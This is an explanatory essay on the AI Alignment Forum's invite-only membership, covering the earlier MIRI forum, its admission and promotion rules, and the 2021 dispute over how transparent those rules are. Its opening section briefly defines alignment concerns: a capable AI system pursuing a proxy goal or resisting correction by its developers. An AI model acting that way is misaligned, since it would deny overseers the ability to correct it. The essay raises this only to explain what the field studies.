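# Invite-only membership at the AI Alignment Forum: quality control or gatekeeping

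## What the Alignment Forum is, and the forum it replaced (2015 to mid-2018)

The AI Alignment Forum (the Forum) is a website where researchers publish and discuss work on AI alignment. Anyone can read it, but only people with an invitation can post without review. Alignment researchers study how to make powerful AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They worry mainly that a very capable system could pursue a proxy for the intended goal, or resist correction once its developers noticed the mistake.

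The Forum is an offshoot of LessWrong, a larger discussion site that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. LessWrong's users write about reasoning, decision-making and AI, among other subjects. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, runs both sites under Oliver Habryka. It was called the LessWrong team until 2021. The sites share code, a database and user accounts. The LessWrong team explained in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) that an independent board, which includes representatives of the major alignment organisations, oversees major decisions about the Forum.

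Anyone can read everything on the Forum without an account. People with an account but no invitation (non-members) can write on LessWrong, where every Forum post and comment also appears automatically (crossposting). A non-member's LessWrong post reaches the Forum only if a member or an administrator chooses to show it there too (promotion), though since August 2021 non-members have also been able to submit to a review queue. Promotion lets authors answer comments on their own post without becoming members. Members post and comment without review and can promote other people's work. *Welcome & FAQ!* puts the number of members at about 50 to 100. The Forum also has its own vote score, Forum karma, which is separate from LessWrong karma.

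Anyone can read discussions on the Alignment Forum, but most people cannot take part in them directly. LessWrong lets the public both read and write. The dispute over membership is almost entirely about who can write, and it began before the Forum existed, on a smaller site with stricter rules.

### The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

That site belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky had helped create. MIRI worked on the mathematics of idealised agents, including how such an agent should make decisions when others can predict it and how to design one that lets its developers correct it (corrigibility). People interested in these problems had been discussing them in a private email group on decision theory and in scattered posts on LessWrong.

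In late 2014, MIRI's Benja Fallenstein welcomed the first users of a new, still unnamed site in *Welcome!* (2014). Anyone could read it, but posting and commenting were by invitation only, and Fallenstein expected no contributions from non-members before early 2015. One reason for a separate site was that the research it was meant for had never been entirely on topic at LessWrong. The other was that MIRI had a backlog of results that were easy enough to write up but hard to motivate for a stranger, and Fallenstein hoped to share them faster with readers who already knew the background assumptions. This second argument rests on the participants' shared vocabulary rather than on any lack of ability among outsiders.

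That December, MIRI asked LessWrong's users to help name the forum in *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI*, and mentioned in passing that only a fairly small group with relevant mathematical backgrounds would be able to post. The replies already contained much of the later dispute. One user asked why MIRI did not simply add a technical section to LessWrong. Another answered that LessWrong had a mixed reputation, and that a site meant to attract mainstream researchers would do well to keep its distance from the stranger material. A third doubted that this would work, because LessWrong's critics could write the same things about the new site and point to the connection. Someone was "somewhat sad about the restricted posting model". Someone else proposed putting the word "Selective" in the name, partly because of how it might look on a CV, so membership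 could evidently serve as a credential as well as permission to post.

A commenter called Sarunas pointed out that MIRI's plan differed from the policy of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians and perhaps the most successful mathematics forum on the internet. Sarunas thought anyone departing from the industry leader should have a clear idea why. MIRI replied that the new forum's purpose differed in several ways. Someone in the thread also suggested talking to David Zureick-Brown, one of MathOverflow's founders. MIRI's organisers took advice from him and another founder, Anton Geraschenko, before drawing up their rules for newcomers, and credited the two with many of the ideas.

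### The two-Like rule

The organisers took the principle of tiers from MathOverflow, where a newcomer starts with few powers and gains more by doing good work. Their version had unusually few steps.

1. The student writes the result up somewhere else, on a personal blog for example, and signs in to MIRI's forum with a Facebook account. (The organisers required Facebook to cut down on spam and meant to add other ways of registering.)
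2. The student posts a title and a link. At this stage only members and the student can see it.
3. One member presses Like. Members can now reply to the link, though the public can see neither the link nor the replies.
4. A second member presses Like, and the link and its replies become visible to everyone. Only members' Likes count.
5. After a few links to good work of their own, the student receives an invitation from the administrators and can then post, comment and Like as a member.

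The organisers deliberately separated the third and fourth steps so that a member who found a newcomer's idea interesting could start talking to its author without waiting for a colleague to agree that it was worth publishing. They also hoped to let members recommend people for membership, and warned that the details would change as the number of users grew.

The organisers described their ideal as a "transparent box where high-quality conversation happens", with a mechanism for letting new contributors in carefully. They openly said it needed barriers, since they saw no way to run a useful place on the internet without serious moderation. The forum was much more open than the email group, but it was harder for newcomers to contribute to than LessWrong, because they had to publish elsewhere first and then wait for two people from a small circle to notice. Still, everyone could know the required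 number in advance. Two ordinary members could make a stranger's link public without asking an administrator, although administrators controlled full membership.

MIRI opened the site to the public in March 2015 as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, after a small group had used it privately for several months. MIRI's launch notice listed eight articles from the private period, three by Fallenstein and the rest by five other people.

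### A narrow subject

The forum also restricted which topics people could discuss, and at the launch this annoyed people more than the admission rule did. In the LessWrong announcement, *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), the organisers defended the narrow focus by saying that academics they had sent to LessWrong wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory. The first version of the rules therefore excluded recent advances in AI and machine learning, along with anything that nobody could yet "usefully" formalise or model mathematically.

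One reader replied that the second exclusion would bar the early, informal work that usually leads to a formal treatment, and would encourage people to dress up vague ideas in symbols. The organisers accepted the point and narrowed the ban to "non-technical philosophizing". They conceded less on machine learning, rewording the rule to exclude "general advances" only where a post did not apply them directly to one of the forum's topics. A second reader found it absurd for a forum on AI safety to rule out AI, dismissed it as an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and declined to take part. This reader argued that theory and practice usually advance together, and that MIRI would learn more from a modest present-day problem, such as how to stop a recommendation engine from showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics, than from models that assume unlimited computing power.

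A commenter who worked for MIRI answered that the rule was looser than it looked. A post on whether deep learning systems could learn human values would be on topic, as would a small experiment in value learning, but a report on how an algorithm scored on a standard benchmark would not. That is a reasonable line for a specialist forum to draw, but the critic had a stronger point. When one of the organisers remarked earlier that the internet had plenty of good places to discuss the latest AI techniques, the critic replied that there was really nowhere to discuss practical AI safety. A specialist venue can be narrow if its field has others, but if it is the only one, its choice of topics starts to determine who belongs to the field.

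### The drift to LessWrong

By mid-2018 many researchers, perhaps most, had stopped posting on the Agent Foundations Forum and were writing on LessWrong instead. This worried one of the forum's regular users, who started a discussion about it on the forum. The user had hoped that the forum would eventually draw in the whole alignment research community rather than only the "MIRI-sphere", and moving to LessWrong looked like a step in the opposite direction. The more critical problem, in the user's view, was that LessWrong could not show only the alignment posts, so anyone who wanted to keep up had to comb through a huge list of irrelevant ones.

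The worry that moving to another site, even an open one, was a step away from uniting the field makes sense if LessWrong was itself a community with its own habits and reputation, which researchers elsewhere might not want to join. MIRI had made much the same argument for building a separate site in the first place. The forum's own record counted against this argument, because after three years its most loyal users still spoke of reaching beyond MIRI's circle as a hope.

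The replies help to explain the drift. One writer admitted to being part of the problem, having never linked or posted on the forum because they believed it was meant for "pages of equations"-style work, which they could not yet produce. The forum's image put this writer off before the two-Like rule could apply. Another had come to think that the "whole party" should happen on LessWrong, where people of different backgrounds could mix, though they would welcome tags for sorting posts. Rohin Shah pointed out that his Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of the field, linked to nearly every alignment post on both sites, but up to two weeks late, so it was not a great solution either.

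Nobody in the exchange defended or attacked the admission rule. The regulars wanted a way to find the work that mattered to them, and the occasional contributors wanted somewhere that did not intimidate them. Serving both groups on a single site with one list of posts and one set of users would have been hard.

### The July 2018 beta

The LessWrong team had been discussing a replacement for the Agent Foundations Forum with the people behind it for several months. On 10 July 2018, team member Raymond Arnold presented the result in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*. Arnold explained that the old site's design had made it hard to maintain and even harder to bring in new researchers. Its subject had also become too narrow. Agent foundations was one of several approaches to alignment, and as AI changed, it seemed important for researchers with different approaches to be in contact with one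 another.

None of these reasons requires restricted membership. Better software and a wider scope would have suited an open site equally well, and Arnold began by crediting LessWrong's accessibility with helping newcomers get up to speed and involved. Arnold's separate argument for restriction was that the research community had at least some needs "best met with a semi-private forum", but the needs were not listed. The closest thing to an explanation was the plan for members to have a focused, technical discussion while newcomers watched and talked about it on LessWrong. The forum would be "semi-private" in that only members could take part, though anyone could read it.

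During the beta, a small number of administrators could invite members, and only members could post and comment on the Forum. Each post also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment. If a LessWrong user wrote a particularly good comment there, an administrator could tag it so that it also appeared on the Forum. The user then gained the right to vote on the Forum, though not necessarily the right to post.

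This was easier for non-members than the old arrangement, but less certain. They could write on LessWrong without an external blog or a Like from anyone, and their comments were public immediately. On MIRI's forum, Likes from two members were enough to publish an outsider's link. In the beta, an administrator decided, and the announcement gave no number or criterion that would guarantee a place. Arnold described the restriction on invitations as a feature of the beta and said the permanent mechanism was still under discussion. The team settled on one before the full launch, which Habryka (2018) announced that October in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*.

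Early on, users asked whether Forum authors would see the replies that non-members left on LessWrong. The team had no firm answer and thought it would depend on the volume and quality of the comments, though Forum authors had been asking for an easier way to find them. One commenter predicted that most authors would read the LessWrong comments, but with somewhat less interest than those of fellow members. Other users asked why so many posts had appeared at once. Participants in a MIRI summer programme had spent the day writing up their ideas, and they supplied much of the first day's content on a site that was meant to reach well beyond MIRI.

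The first complaint was about status. Because the two sites shared a database, LessWrong marked posts and comments that belonged to the Forum and showed their Forum karma, labelled with the Greek letter omega, next to their ordinary karma. One LessWrong user objected that only people with a moderator's approval received the omega tags and votes, writing, "I hate that there's now even more explicit status stratification" and "Please at least hide our lack of worth from us". Crossposting let non-members join the conversation, but it also showed them who ranked above them. MIRI's old forum had been more exclusive, but it was on a separate site, so a LessWrong user could go for years without being reminded of it.

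Another user suggested getting around the difficulty by letting everyone create their own karma scores and their own view of LessWrong. The Forum would then be just the view that shows one particular set of people. Readers could apply or ignore its members' list as a filter, and others could publish rival lists. The beta had only one list, which the administrators maintained.

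## The launch rules and how they worked in practice (October 2018 to early 2021)

The Forum left beta on 29 October 2018. Its four developers, Habryka, Ben Pace, Arnold and Jim Babcock, published an FAQ with the admission rules that the July announcement had not settled. They put the membership at about 50 to 100 people and expected it to grow "rarely and slowly". Everyone else was to take part through LessWrong.

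The first members were researchers at a small group of organisations, along with those researchers' collaborators. The developers listed MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the funder Open Philanthropy. They planned to appoint a moderator from each of CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI and let all four invite people, because they thought researchers knew the field and their own colleagues better than website designers did. Outsiders could apply through a short form on the site. The developers suggested it for regular LessWrong contributors who wanted to point to their best work, and for full-time researchers in neighbouring fields. They did not say what standard applicants had to meet or when to expect an answer.

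The developers also said in the FAQ that 50 to 100 people worked in the field. If that was right, the membership list included nearly everyone who needed to be on it in 2018, and restricting it did little harm. But the list grew rarely and slowly, so it would cover less of the field if the field grew faster.

Habryka described the split between the two sites as a compromise that most sciences have to make. Specialists need to talk to people who share their background knowledge, but a field also needs public discussion to spread its ideas and let newcomers prove themselves. Making it easier to start doing alignment research was one of the project's core goals, so the team also arranged several series of introductory posts. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote one on agents that are part of the world they reason about, and Rohin Shah of CHAI compiled another on how AI systems might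 learn human values. Habryka advised aspiring researchers to read these and comment on the LessWrong copies.

The developers set a low bar for members' posts, welcoming anything a researcher would mention to a colleague in the lab or at a workshop. Because the rules controlled who could post rather than what they posted, a member could publish a half-formed thought immediately, but a non-member had to wait for somebody to promote even a finished result. The team imported the posts from MIRI's old forum but not its two-Like rule, and the new rules did not specify how much support an outsider's contribution needed.

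### What the invitees wanted

The team had sent a survey to everyone it invited to the beta and received 34 replies. Respondents rated eight kinds of post by how often they wanted to see them, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). Theoretical research typical of MIRI or CHAI came first, with a mean of 4.4. Machine-learning research typical of the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind scored 4.2, and good informal discussion of research methods and assumptions scored 4.1. Respondents were less interested in summaries of earlier work (3.7), formal work on loosely related topics (3.5) and informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI (3.3). General AI forecasting and technical ideas unrelated to alignment tied for last at 2.2, or roughly one post every three or four months.

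These answers support the new site's wider scope, since MIRI's forum had excluded most machine learning. They also suggest that invitees wanted a place to think aloud as much as to publish.

Another question asked whether integration with LessWrong would make respondents contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant that it would not matter. The mean was 3.7 and the median 3, with only one answer below 3. If all 34 people answered, at least half must have said it would not matter, and between 8 and 16 expected to contribute more.

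This is fair evidence that LessWrong did not put off the people who replied. It does not show how many other people LessWrong put off, because researchers who wanted nothing to do with the site had less reason to join the beta or answer its survey. The team did not publish the number of invitations, so the response rate is unknown. The survey also did not reach people without an invitation, who had the most to lose from the membership rule, and none of the published questions was about whether to restrict membership.

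### Following one comment

Suppose a student without an invitation reads a Forum post on LessWrong and writes a comment there pointing out a gap in the argument. The comment appears on LessWrong immediately and can earn LessWrong karma, but people reading the same post on the Forum do not see it.

A member who sees the comment can promote it. If a member replies to it and marks the reply for the Forum, the software also promotes the student's comment, even if no one has decided that it deserves promotion. The student keeps full ownership of the comment and can respond to members who reply to it. The student also starts to earn Forum karma and can cast votes that count toward the totals on Forum content. But the student still sees "not a member" in the corner of the screen after logging in to the Forum.

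| | Non-member, nothing promoted | Non-member, one comment promoted | Member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on the LessWrong copy of a Forum post | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote with Forum karma | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answer members' replies to one's own promoted comment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comment anywhere on the Forum without review | No | No | Yes |
| Start a Forum post without review | No | No | Yes |
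| Promote other people's comments | No | No | Yes |

To become a member, the student has to do this repeatedly. According to Habryka, the system would automatically recommend people to the moderators as candidates if members often promoted their work and they had earned a significant amount of Forum karma. Habryka did not define "often" or "significant", and the moderators could still turn a candidate down. In theory this is sensible, because strangers can become candidates through their work, without an introduction. But it depends on members and moderators regularly looking through LessWrong for things to promote.

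### Getting invited

On 23 June 2019, eight months after the launch, Chris_Leong (2019) pointed out in *How does one get invited to the alignment forum?* that the site had an application link but gave very little detail about the kind of work that would earn an invitation. Chris_Leong did not want fixed criteria and was happy for moderators to use their judgement, and asked only for a better description of what they were looking for, so that people would have something to work towards.

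A moderator replied that the Forum had been in "something of a transition period", in which nobody was paying active attention to promoting posts and comments or adding users. The moderator expected to take on the job soon, and planned to read a candidate's comments on Forum posts and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?" The moderator found it harder to explain what made a comment helpful or insightful.

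Later in the same thread, a new member asked why they had been approved, since other people wanted to know what got someone approved. The moderator recalled going through a batch of old applications shortly before a writing day at MIRI's summer programme and approving three or four people. People usually became members by writing good LessWrong comments that members then promoted, by doing alignment work that the moderator already knew and thought was good, or by attending an event whose participants the team thought should be members.

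The writing day was an event of this kind. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) records that all participants in the MIRI Summer Fellows Program spent 22 August 2019 writing posts for the Forum. They produced 34 in less than 24 hours, according to *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #1*. The previous year's participants had written 28, which Pace collected in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (2019). The programme may well have chosen its participants carefully, and a day of writing is a reasonable way to introduce new people. But MIRI's selection opened the Forum to a whole group at once, while individual applicants waited for a moderator to find the time.

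Of these three ways in, only commenting on LessWrong was open to someone unknown in the field, and it had suffered most from the lack of attention. The application form did not make up for this. In the replies to Peter Hase's *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), the team explained that it did not respond to applications but considered them when it sent out a round of invitations. Hase had applied twice in 2020 without hearing back.

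### "Haphazard" promotion

In the Forum's open thread for October 2019, a non-member complained that they could not see why some of their LessWrong writing had been promoted to the Forum and other pieces had not. Their only post there compared decision theories. A post on deliberation and two questions, one about iterative approaches to alignment and one about coordination on AI projects, were missing, although the writer thought these were more relevant.

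The author called the process haphazard, asked for an explanation of it or more control over it, and was willing to apply for membership if necessary. Failing that, the author wanted the Forum to remove all of the author's work that it had promoted. Visitors to the author's Forum profile would see a collection that other people had picked, and might draw the wrong conclusions about the author's alignment work.

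The rules in the reply differed from those Habryka had announced a year earlier, which let any member promote any post or comment. (The FAQ was inconsistent, giving this power to members in one passage and to moderators in another.) By October 2019, members could promote comments, but only eight people could promote a non-member's post: Garrabrant, Demski, Shah, Habryka, Pace and three users called Vaniver, Vika and ricraz. Other members could suggest a post, and Vaniver, the Forum's administrator, usually handled the suggestions and had the final say. Most non-member comments on the Forum were probably there because a member had wanted to reply to them.

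The author then asked whether silence meant that every moderator had read the post and decided it did not belong, or that they had been busy and missed it. Two people replied that the second was more likely. One of them admitted to promoting posts "pretty haphazardly" and could not remember ever promoting one that they had not known about before it appeared.

That admission is the most important part of the exchange. If moderators mostly promote work they have heard about in advance, a good post by a stranger can go unpromoted without anyone having judged it. The automatic recommendations for membership would then have the same bias, since they are based on the number of promotions. Nobody in the thread described a deliberate decision to keep people out. The moderators were volunteers with too little time for the work, and one of them offered to raise the problem with Vaniver.

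Promotion still brought in many people. In *Welcome & FAQ!*, the LessWrong team reported several hundred contributors and 50 to 100 members, along with about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in almost three years. Some of those contributors may have come over with the archive of MIRI's forum, and others may have written a single comment that got a reply from a member. Even so, the Forum evidently published many more people than it admitted as members.

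### Whether admission amounted to peer review

The developers wrote in the FAQ that twenty years earlier they might have founded a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could offer much faster and more comprehensive peer review. At an ordinary journal, reviewers read each paper closely before the editors accept it. The Forum checked the author once, or had a moderator glance at the post, and left further review to comments and votes.

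Shah gave one reason to be careful with the votes. Shah had written the earlier material in the series on value learning to win over readers with a different outlook, loosely associated with MIRI. The later chapter, which presented the view Shah wanted to get across, received fewer votes than most of that material. Shah also looked at about 20 recent Forum posts and attributed all of them to that outlook except the newsletters and a retrospective. This is one author's impression, and the later chapter may have been weaker. But if it is right, Forum karma partly measured agreement among the people who were already there.

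In February 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret began reviewing Forum posts in depth to find out what peer review in alignment might look like (*Reviews for the Alignment Forum*). In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, Shimi (2021) admitted to not knowing how to write a good review of a technical Forum post. People tended to comment on whatever was closest to their own research, whereas authors in established fields could get a careful reading if they were lucky. Members of the LessWrong team supported the project, but it was unofficial. The reviewers hoped it would produce guidelines for an official process.

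Respondents described uneven feedback on the Forum. Charlie Steiner had received none on one post. Gordon Seidoh Worley could not tell whether readers had ignored a proposed research method because they disagreed with it or because they found it obvious. Daniel Kokotajlo believed that an argument many people cited with approval was wrong. Kokotajlo suggested reviewing the posts with the most karma first, because undiscovered mistakes there would do the most damage. johnswentworth did not want harsh scrutiny to become the default, since much of the work was exploratory, but thought authors should be able to ask for it when they were confident of a result. Shimi similarly suggested an optional review for more polished work, with a tag to mark reviewed posts.

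One of the posts they reviewed was Kokotajlo's own, about how likely it was that developers could build transformative AI with existing ideas if they had a trillion times more computing power. In the discussion of *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, Kokotajlo objected that the post did not assume, as the reviewers had claimed, that so much computing power would be available soon. Its argument was that if a trillionfold increase would very probably be enough, readers should also take more seriously the possibility that a much smaller one would be. One reviewer admitted misreading a key sentence but still did not see why examples that needed a trillionfold increase should change anyone's mind about a millionfold one.

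The disagreement then narrowed to a question about probability, which another commenter illustrated with two fair coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player scores 2 when the second coin lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a score of 3 and leaves a 50% chance each of 1 and 2, because the second coin does not affect whether the player scored 1. Scaling up the original chances in proportion would wrongly give 67% and 33%. In the same way, ruling out very large computing requirements does not necessarily make very small ones more likely. Kokotajlo came to find a version of this point reasonable but still thought that the post should shift people's estimates for smaller increases.

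This was only one review, and the author had volunteered for it, but it exposed an ambiguous sentence and a hidden assumption about probability, neither of which a vote can identify. *Review AI Alignment posts...*, a later post, reports that many people in the field had asked for this kind of scrutiny over several years. Its writer hesitated to set up anything official, partly for lack of time and partly because researchers had not yet settled on common methods, which made it hard to create shared standards of quality. The moderator who struggled in 2019 to say what made a comment worth promoting may have run into the same difficulty.

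## The 2021 complaint and the arguments on each side

Peter Hase was a PhD student working on interpretability, the study of how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. In August 2020, Hase began a long review of recent interpretability papers, and Owen Shen joined as co-author. Shen was a member of the Forum, but Hase was not. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, Hase described trying to become a member. Habryka's most detailed defence of the rules is in the replies.

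### Three applications

Hase applied twice in 2020 and got no answer, though the second application gave details of the PhD and the research. In December, Shen contacted a moderator, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong so that the team could promote it. Hase and Shen declined because Shen could post it directly on the Forum. Hase then applied a third time, explained the collaboration, and again heard nothing. In April 2021, a week before publication, Shen wrote to a moderator again. Hase learned only then that the usual way to become a member was through LessWrong.

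Shen published the review with Hase listed as co-author, but Hase could not answer comments on it. A moderator had offered to promote any replies Hase wrote on LessWrong, but in the end Shen dealt with the comments and corrections. A week or two later, Shen asked whether the review had changed the team's mind about Hase. The moderator said no, explained that nobody was in charge of promoting people, and was then too busy to look into it for a few weeks. Hase wrote the complaint instead.

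Hase complained that three applications had produced no direct contact with the team, so an applicant who didn't know an insider would have made no progress, and that it had taken about six months to find out how membership worked. Hase accepted that the Forum needed a standard, and asked only that the team publish it and make moderators easier to reach and answerable for their decisions.

Habryka apologised and explained that Shen had been writing to Ben Pace on Facebook Messenger, and that Pace, who was busy with two other projects, had treated the messages as a chat among friends. A chat button in the corner of the site would have reached an administrator, usually within a day, but Hase had never realised what the button was for, and Shen had disabled it years earlier and forgotten about it. In this case, contacting a moderator personally was slower than using the public route would have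 been. This is some evidence against favouritism, but it does not help applicants who did not know the public route existed.

The restriction on comments was a bug. Authors had a right of reply, but nobody had extended it to co-authors. Habryka promised to write the fix that night.

The team had considered Hase for membership and decided that Hase did not yet meet the bar. Habryka thought the review was great but would want more highly relevant papers or excellent references. Habryka also admitted to a possible blind spot. Interpretability researchers could publish in ordinary computer science journals more easily than agent foundations researchers, so the moderators had not seen much of their work. Habryka had recently come to think interpretability was more important and expected that the decision might soon look silly.

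The team's admission that it had not followed interpretability research closely matters more than the bug. The team invited people with a long record of alignment work that it considered good, so rejecting an interpretability researcher partly reflected what the moderators happened to read.

### Would researchers have joined an open forum?

Habryka's main argument for restricting the Forum came from conversations before the launch. Almost all the researchers the team consulted said they would not take part in an open online forum because the quality of such forums was so low. The Forum attracted them almost entirely because it was restricted, which meant they could count on the comments being worth reading and send a colleague a link without worrying about what strangers had written under the post.

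A commenter who had helped to design the Forum added that it would be much easier to start strict and loosen later. An open forum might do well for a while and then gradually deteriorate, and the team would then have to take access away from people who already had it. But the commenter also acknowledged that comments on LessWrong were pretty good, and Habryka ranked them among the best on the internet, though generally below the Forum's. LessWrong is open to anyone, so it shows that active moderation can keep an open site at a decent standard, though not that the researchers would have been satisfied with that standard.

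The evidence for their preference is Habryka's recollection, and the team had presumably consulted the people it most hoped to recruit. Even so, the claim is plausible, because established researchers already had colleagues to talk to and could easily ignore a new website.

Hase agreed that the Forum should aim for a high proportion of good comments, but disagreed with Habryka about how many good contributors the rules kept out. Neither had figures, but Habryka thought promotion from LessWrong would catch most worthwhile contributions, while Hase suspected that it missed a fair number.

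### Members as editors

According to Habryka, Hase had misunderstood what membership was for. Members could promote other people's work, so membership was more like editing a journal or sitting on a conference committee than publishing a paper. Academics do not expect to become editors by filling in a form, and Habryka thought those positions were even harder to get, and less transparent, than Forum membership.

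Hase called this a "huge shift in concepts" and wanted the website to explain it. It also surprised at least one existing member, who did not think of promotion as something members did. This member had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post, and when unsure about a post, pressed a button that suggested it to the moderators. Habryka conceded that a few users did almost all the promoting and most did very little, but replied that the bar for membership had to reflect what every member could do.

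That is a good reason to be careful about who can promote, but a weaker reason to be equally careful about who can post. The team could have let trusted authors publish without review while reserving promotion for a smaller group, much as it had done with posts in 2019. Nobody in the thread proposed separating the two powers. Doing so would have considerably weakened the editorial argument, although the team would still have had to decide which authors to trust.

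### The comparison with journals

Hase feared that AI researchers would take the field less seriously if they discovered that its forum was closed to them. Habryka was puzzled by this standard, arguing that most academic discussion took place in private, while anyone could read the Forum and reply on LessWrong. Habryka also asked which other fields had a comparable forum without very high standards for membership.

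Habryka and Hase used "closed" in different senses. Habryka meant that a contribution had to meet a high standard before it appeared. Hase meant that an arbitrary person had no way to join. By Hase's definition, journals and conferences are open, because anyone can submit a paper and, if it is accepted, join the discussion. Hase had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get the review onto the Forum.

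Habryka objected that Hase was comparing Forum membership with journal submission, when the fair comparison was between submitting a paper and writing a LessWrong post, perhaps followed by a message to an administrator. Habryka argued that the post took less effort and drew replies at once, whereas journals seldom had comment sections. Conferences allowed discussion, but they might seem accessible to Hase only because computer scientists were used to attending them. To a non-academic like Habryka, they looked much harder to enter.

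Rohin Shah agreed with much of this but doubted that academics would. On paper, only members could submit to the Forum, while anyone could submit to a journal. Shah saw two possible answers:

- The Forum resembled the conversations researchers have at a conference, which are usually private, more than it resembled the published proceedings.
- Conferences were less open than their rules implied, because even with anonymous review an outsider had to follow conventions that only existing academics knew, many of them barely related to quality.

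Shah thought neither argument would persuade outsiders. People who did not follow the Forum would not see it as a conversation, and Hase's review was very close to a publishable literature survey. Most academics also did not accept that their conferences kept outsiders away in this way.

Shah then proposed dropping the word "closed" and asking separately who could read a discussion and who could write in it. The Forum had made alignment research much more publicly readable than academic work. After reading the thread, Shah thought it was also more publicly writable than academia. Shah had not thought so before because nobody had seemed to be carefully deciding which LessWrong posts to promote. Either way, Shah did not expect academics to see it as more writable.

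Shah's change of mind matters because in 2019 Shah had been one of the eight people who could promote a non-member's post. If even Shah did not regard a LessWrong post as a submission, a newcomer was unlikely to. The two also differed in practice, since a journal's editors have to make a decision on a submitted paper, but nobody at the Forum had to consider a LessWrong post unless its author knew to ask. Habryka was right that writing the post was easy, but earlier complaints about haphazard promotion had shown that an author could not count on anyone considering it.

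### Trials, queues and feedback

Hase asked why the Forum did not admit people for a trial period. Habryka replied that the team had discussed this before the launch, and that almost everyone it consulted expected people to be disappointed or angry if a trial ended without membership, however clearly the team had warned them. Habryka had felt much the same after internships that were very unlikely to lead to a job. Habryka added that trials would need a lot of moderation, and that angry people could make life unpleasant for the moderators.

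Hase understood the psychological point but wondered how a failed trial could be worse than never getting one. Hase also had a gut suspicion that a community refusing to hold trials was too fragile to grow, or did not want to. Hase stressed that neither was necessarily true of the Forum, and that a good opinion of the field outweighed the suspicion, but predicted that other researchers would react the same way.

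In an ordinary submission queue, nobody else can see a finished piece until a moderator accepts it. Habryka thought this bred resentment, because people might spend dozens of hours on a piece before learning whether they would benefit from it. Prospective authors had often given this as a reason for avoiding journals. On LessWrong, they got votes and replies immediately, and promotion to the Forum was a bonus.

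Labour was the other obstacle. By Habryka's estimate, giving feedback on every piece of content would occupy two or three people full-time. Rejecting most of it without a reason would make authors feel powerless and bring them to the team's door demanding explanations. (The founders of a planned journal for the field intend to pay their reviewers, according to *An alignment journal*.)

Hase pointed out that the Forum already rejected work without giving a reason, and that authors could not tell when members looked at their posts or how they decided what to promote. Hase argued that a one-sentence explanation should anger people less than no explanation, provided the Forum had promised only one sentence. Hase's main objection was that the process was passive, since authors could only post on LessWrong and hope. Whatever the standard was, Hase thought the process would feel better if authors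 could request promotion and learn why a request had failed.

Habryka said that authors could in effect do this already. If nobody had promoted their post after a day, they could ask through the chat button and get a straight answer within 24 hours. One or two people a month did so, and Habryka could easily have handled ten times as many. This was far less work than the estimated two or three full-time jobs, but that estimate was for giving everybody feedback, whereas these requests came only from authors who knew they could ask. A queue with short explanations would require an amount of work somewhere between the two, and the team could not know how much without trying it.

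Habryka also conceded that the existing design worked less well for authors who saw little value in a LessWrong post that did not reach the Forum. They had to do all the work in advance, as they would for a journal, but with less certainty of a decision and less recourse if it went against them. Habryka named Hase as a good example and said the team needed to think harder about such users. The argument about early rewards works for people who already like LessWrong but applies much less to academics who would rather publish elsewhere. Those academics were among the people a field-wide forum had most reason to attract.

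### LessWrong as the way in

Hase found it strange that researchers should have to enter an AI safety forum through a site about rationality. Habryka answered that it was hard to get people to check several websites regularly. Many of the researchers the team most wanted were already reading LessWrong, and earlier alignment forums had usually failed to reach critical mass. Habryka thought this one would have failed too without the connection to LessWrong. Hase found that explanation plausible, and the drift away from MIRI's old forum fits it.

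Hase was concerned about the field's reputation. According to Hase, candidates for professorships avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks because it would lose them an offer, except perhaps at Berkeley. Hase had an academic audience on Twitter and did not want the review to appear only on LessWrong, which newcomers would take for a rationality forum. LessWrong also prominently featured essays by Scott Alexander, a blogger who had become controversial after coverage in the *New York Times*. Hase worried that the association might help to politicise AI safety, as had happened with climate change, but acknowledged that this might be too pessimistic.

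Habryka called the concern valid. It was one of the subjects the team had discussed most when setting up the Forum, and the team had decided that the benefits of the connection to LessWrong outweighed its drawbacks. Habryka thought LessWrong's culture, despite its flaws, was a healthy setting for alignment research.

Hase suggested splitting the Forum into one channel for members and another for new posters, so that members could find promising work without visiting LessWrong. Habryka was willing to reconsider the Forum's relationship with LessWrong from time to time but lacked the staff. Sharing code and data made the two sites much less work to run, the team was already swamped, and Habryka was struggling to manage it at its existing size. A small team dedicated to the Forum would have made bigger changes possible.

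Both sides relied on experience. Habryka could point to a functioning forum, which is decent evidence that the arrangement attracted enough people to survive. But the Forum's traffic would not include researchers who stayed away because of LessWrong, so its success is little evidence about the drawback Hase had in mind.

### Why nobody had stated the standard

The designer who defended a high bar thought it made the standard opaque and unpredictable "by necessity", because it was hard to know who was suitable for membership. The design was meant to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. Non-members were supposed to feel comfortable posting on LessWrong, and members would promote the non-members' best work. The designer admitted that this was obviously not working very well.

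Hase did not object to a high bar but thought outsiders needed a way to see where it was. The application form said that the Forum accepted very few new members and suggested posting on LessWrong, but it did not mention the long track record or the degree of trust that Habryka described in the thread. Hase warned that relying so heavily on trust could make the Forum look like an "old boys' club", and said the team should both avoid that impression and make sure that access was fair. Hase proposed publishing acceptance rates or examples of successful track records. Chris_Leong had asked for similar guidance in 2019.

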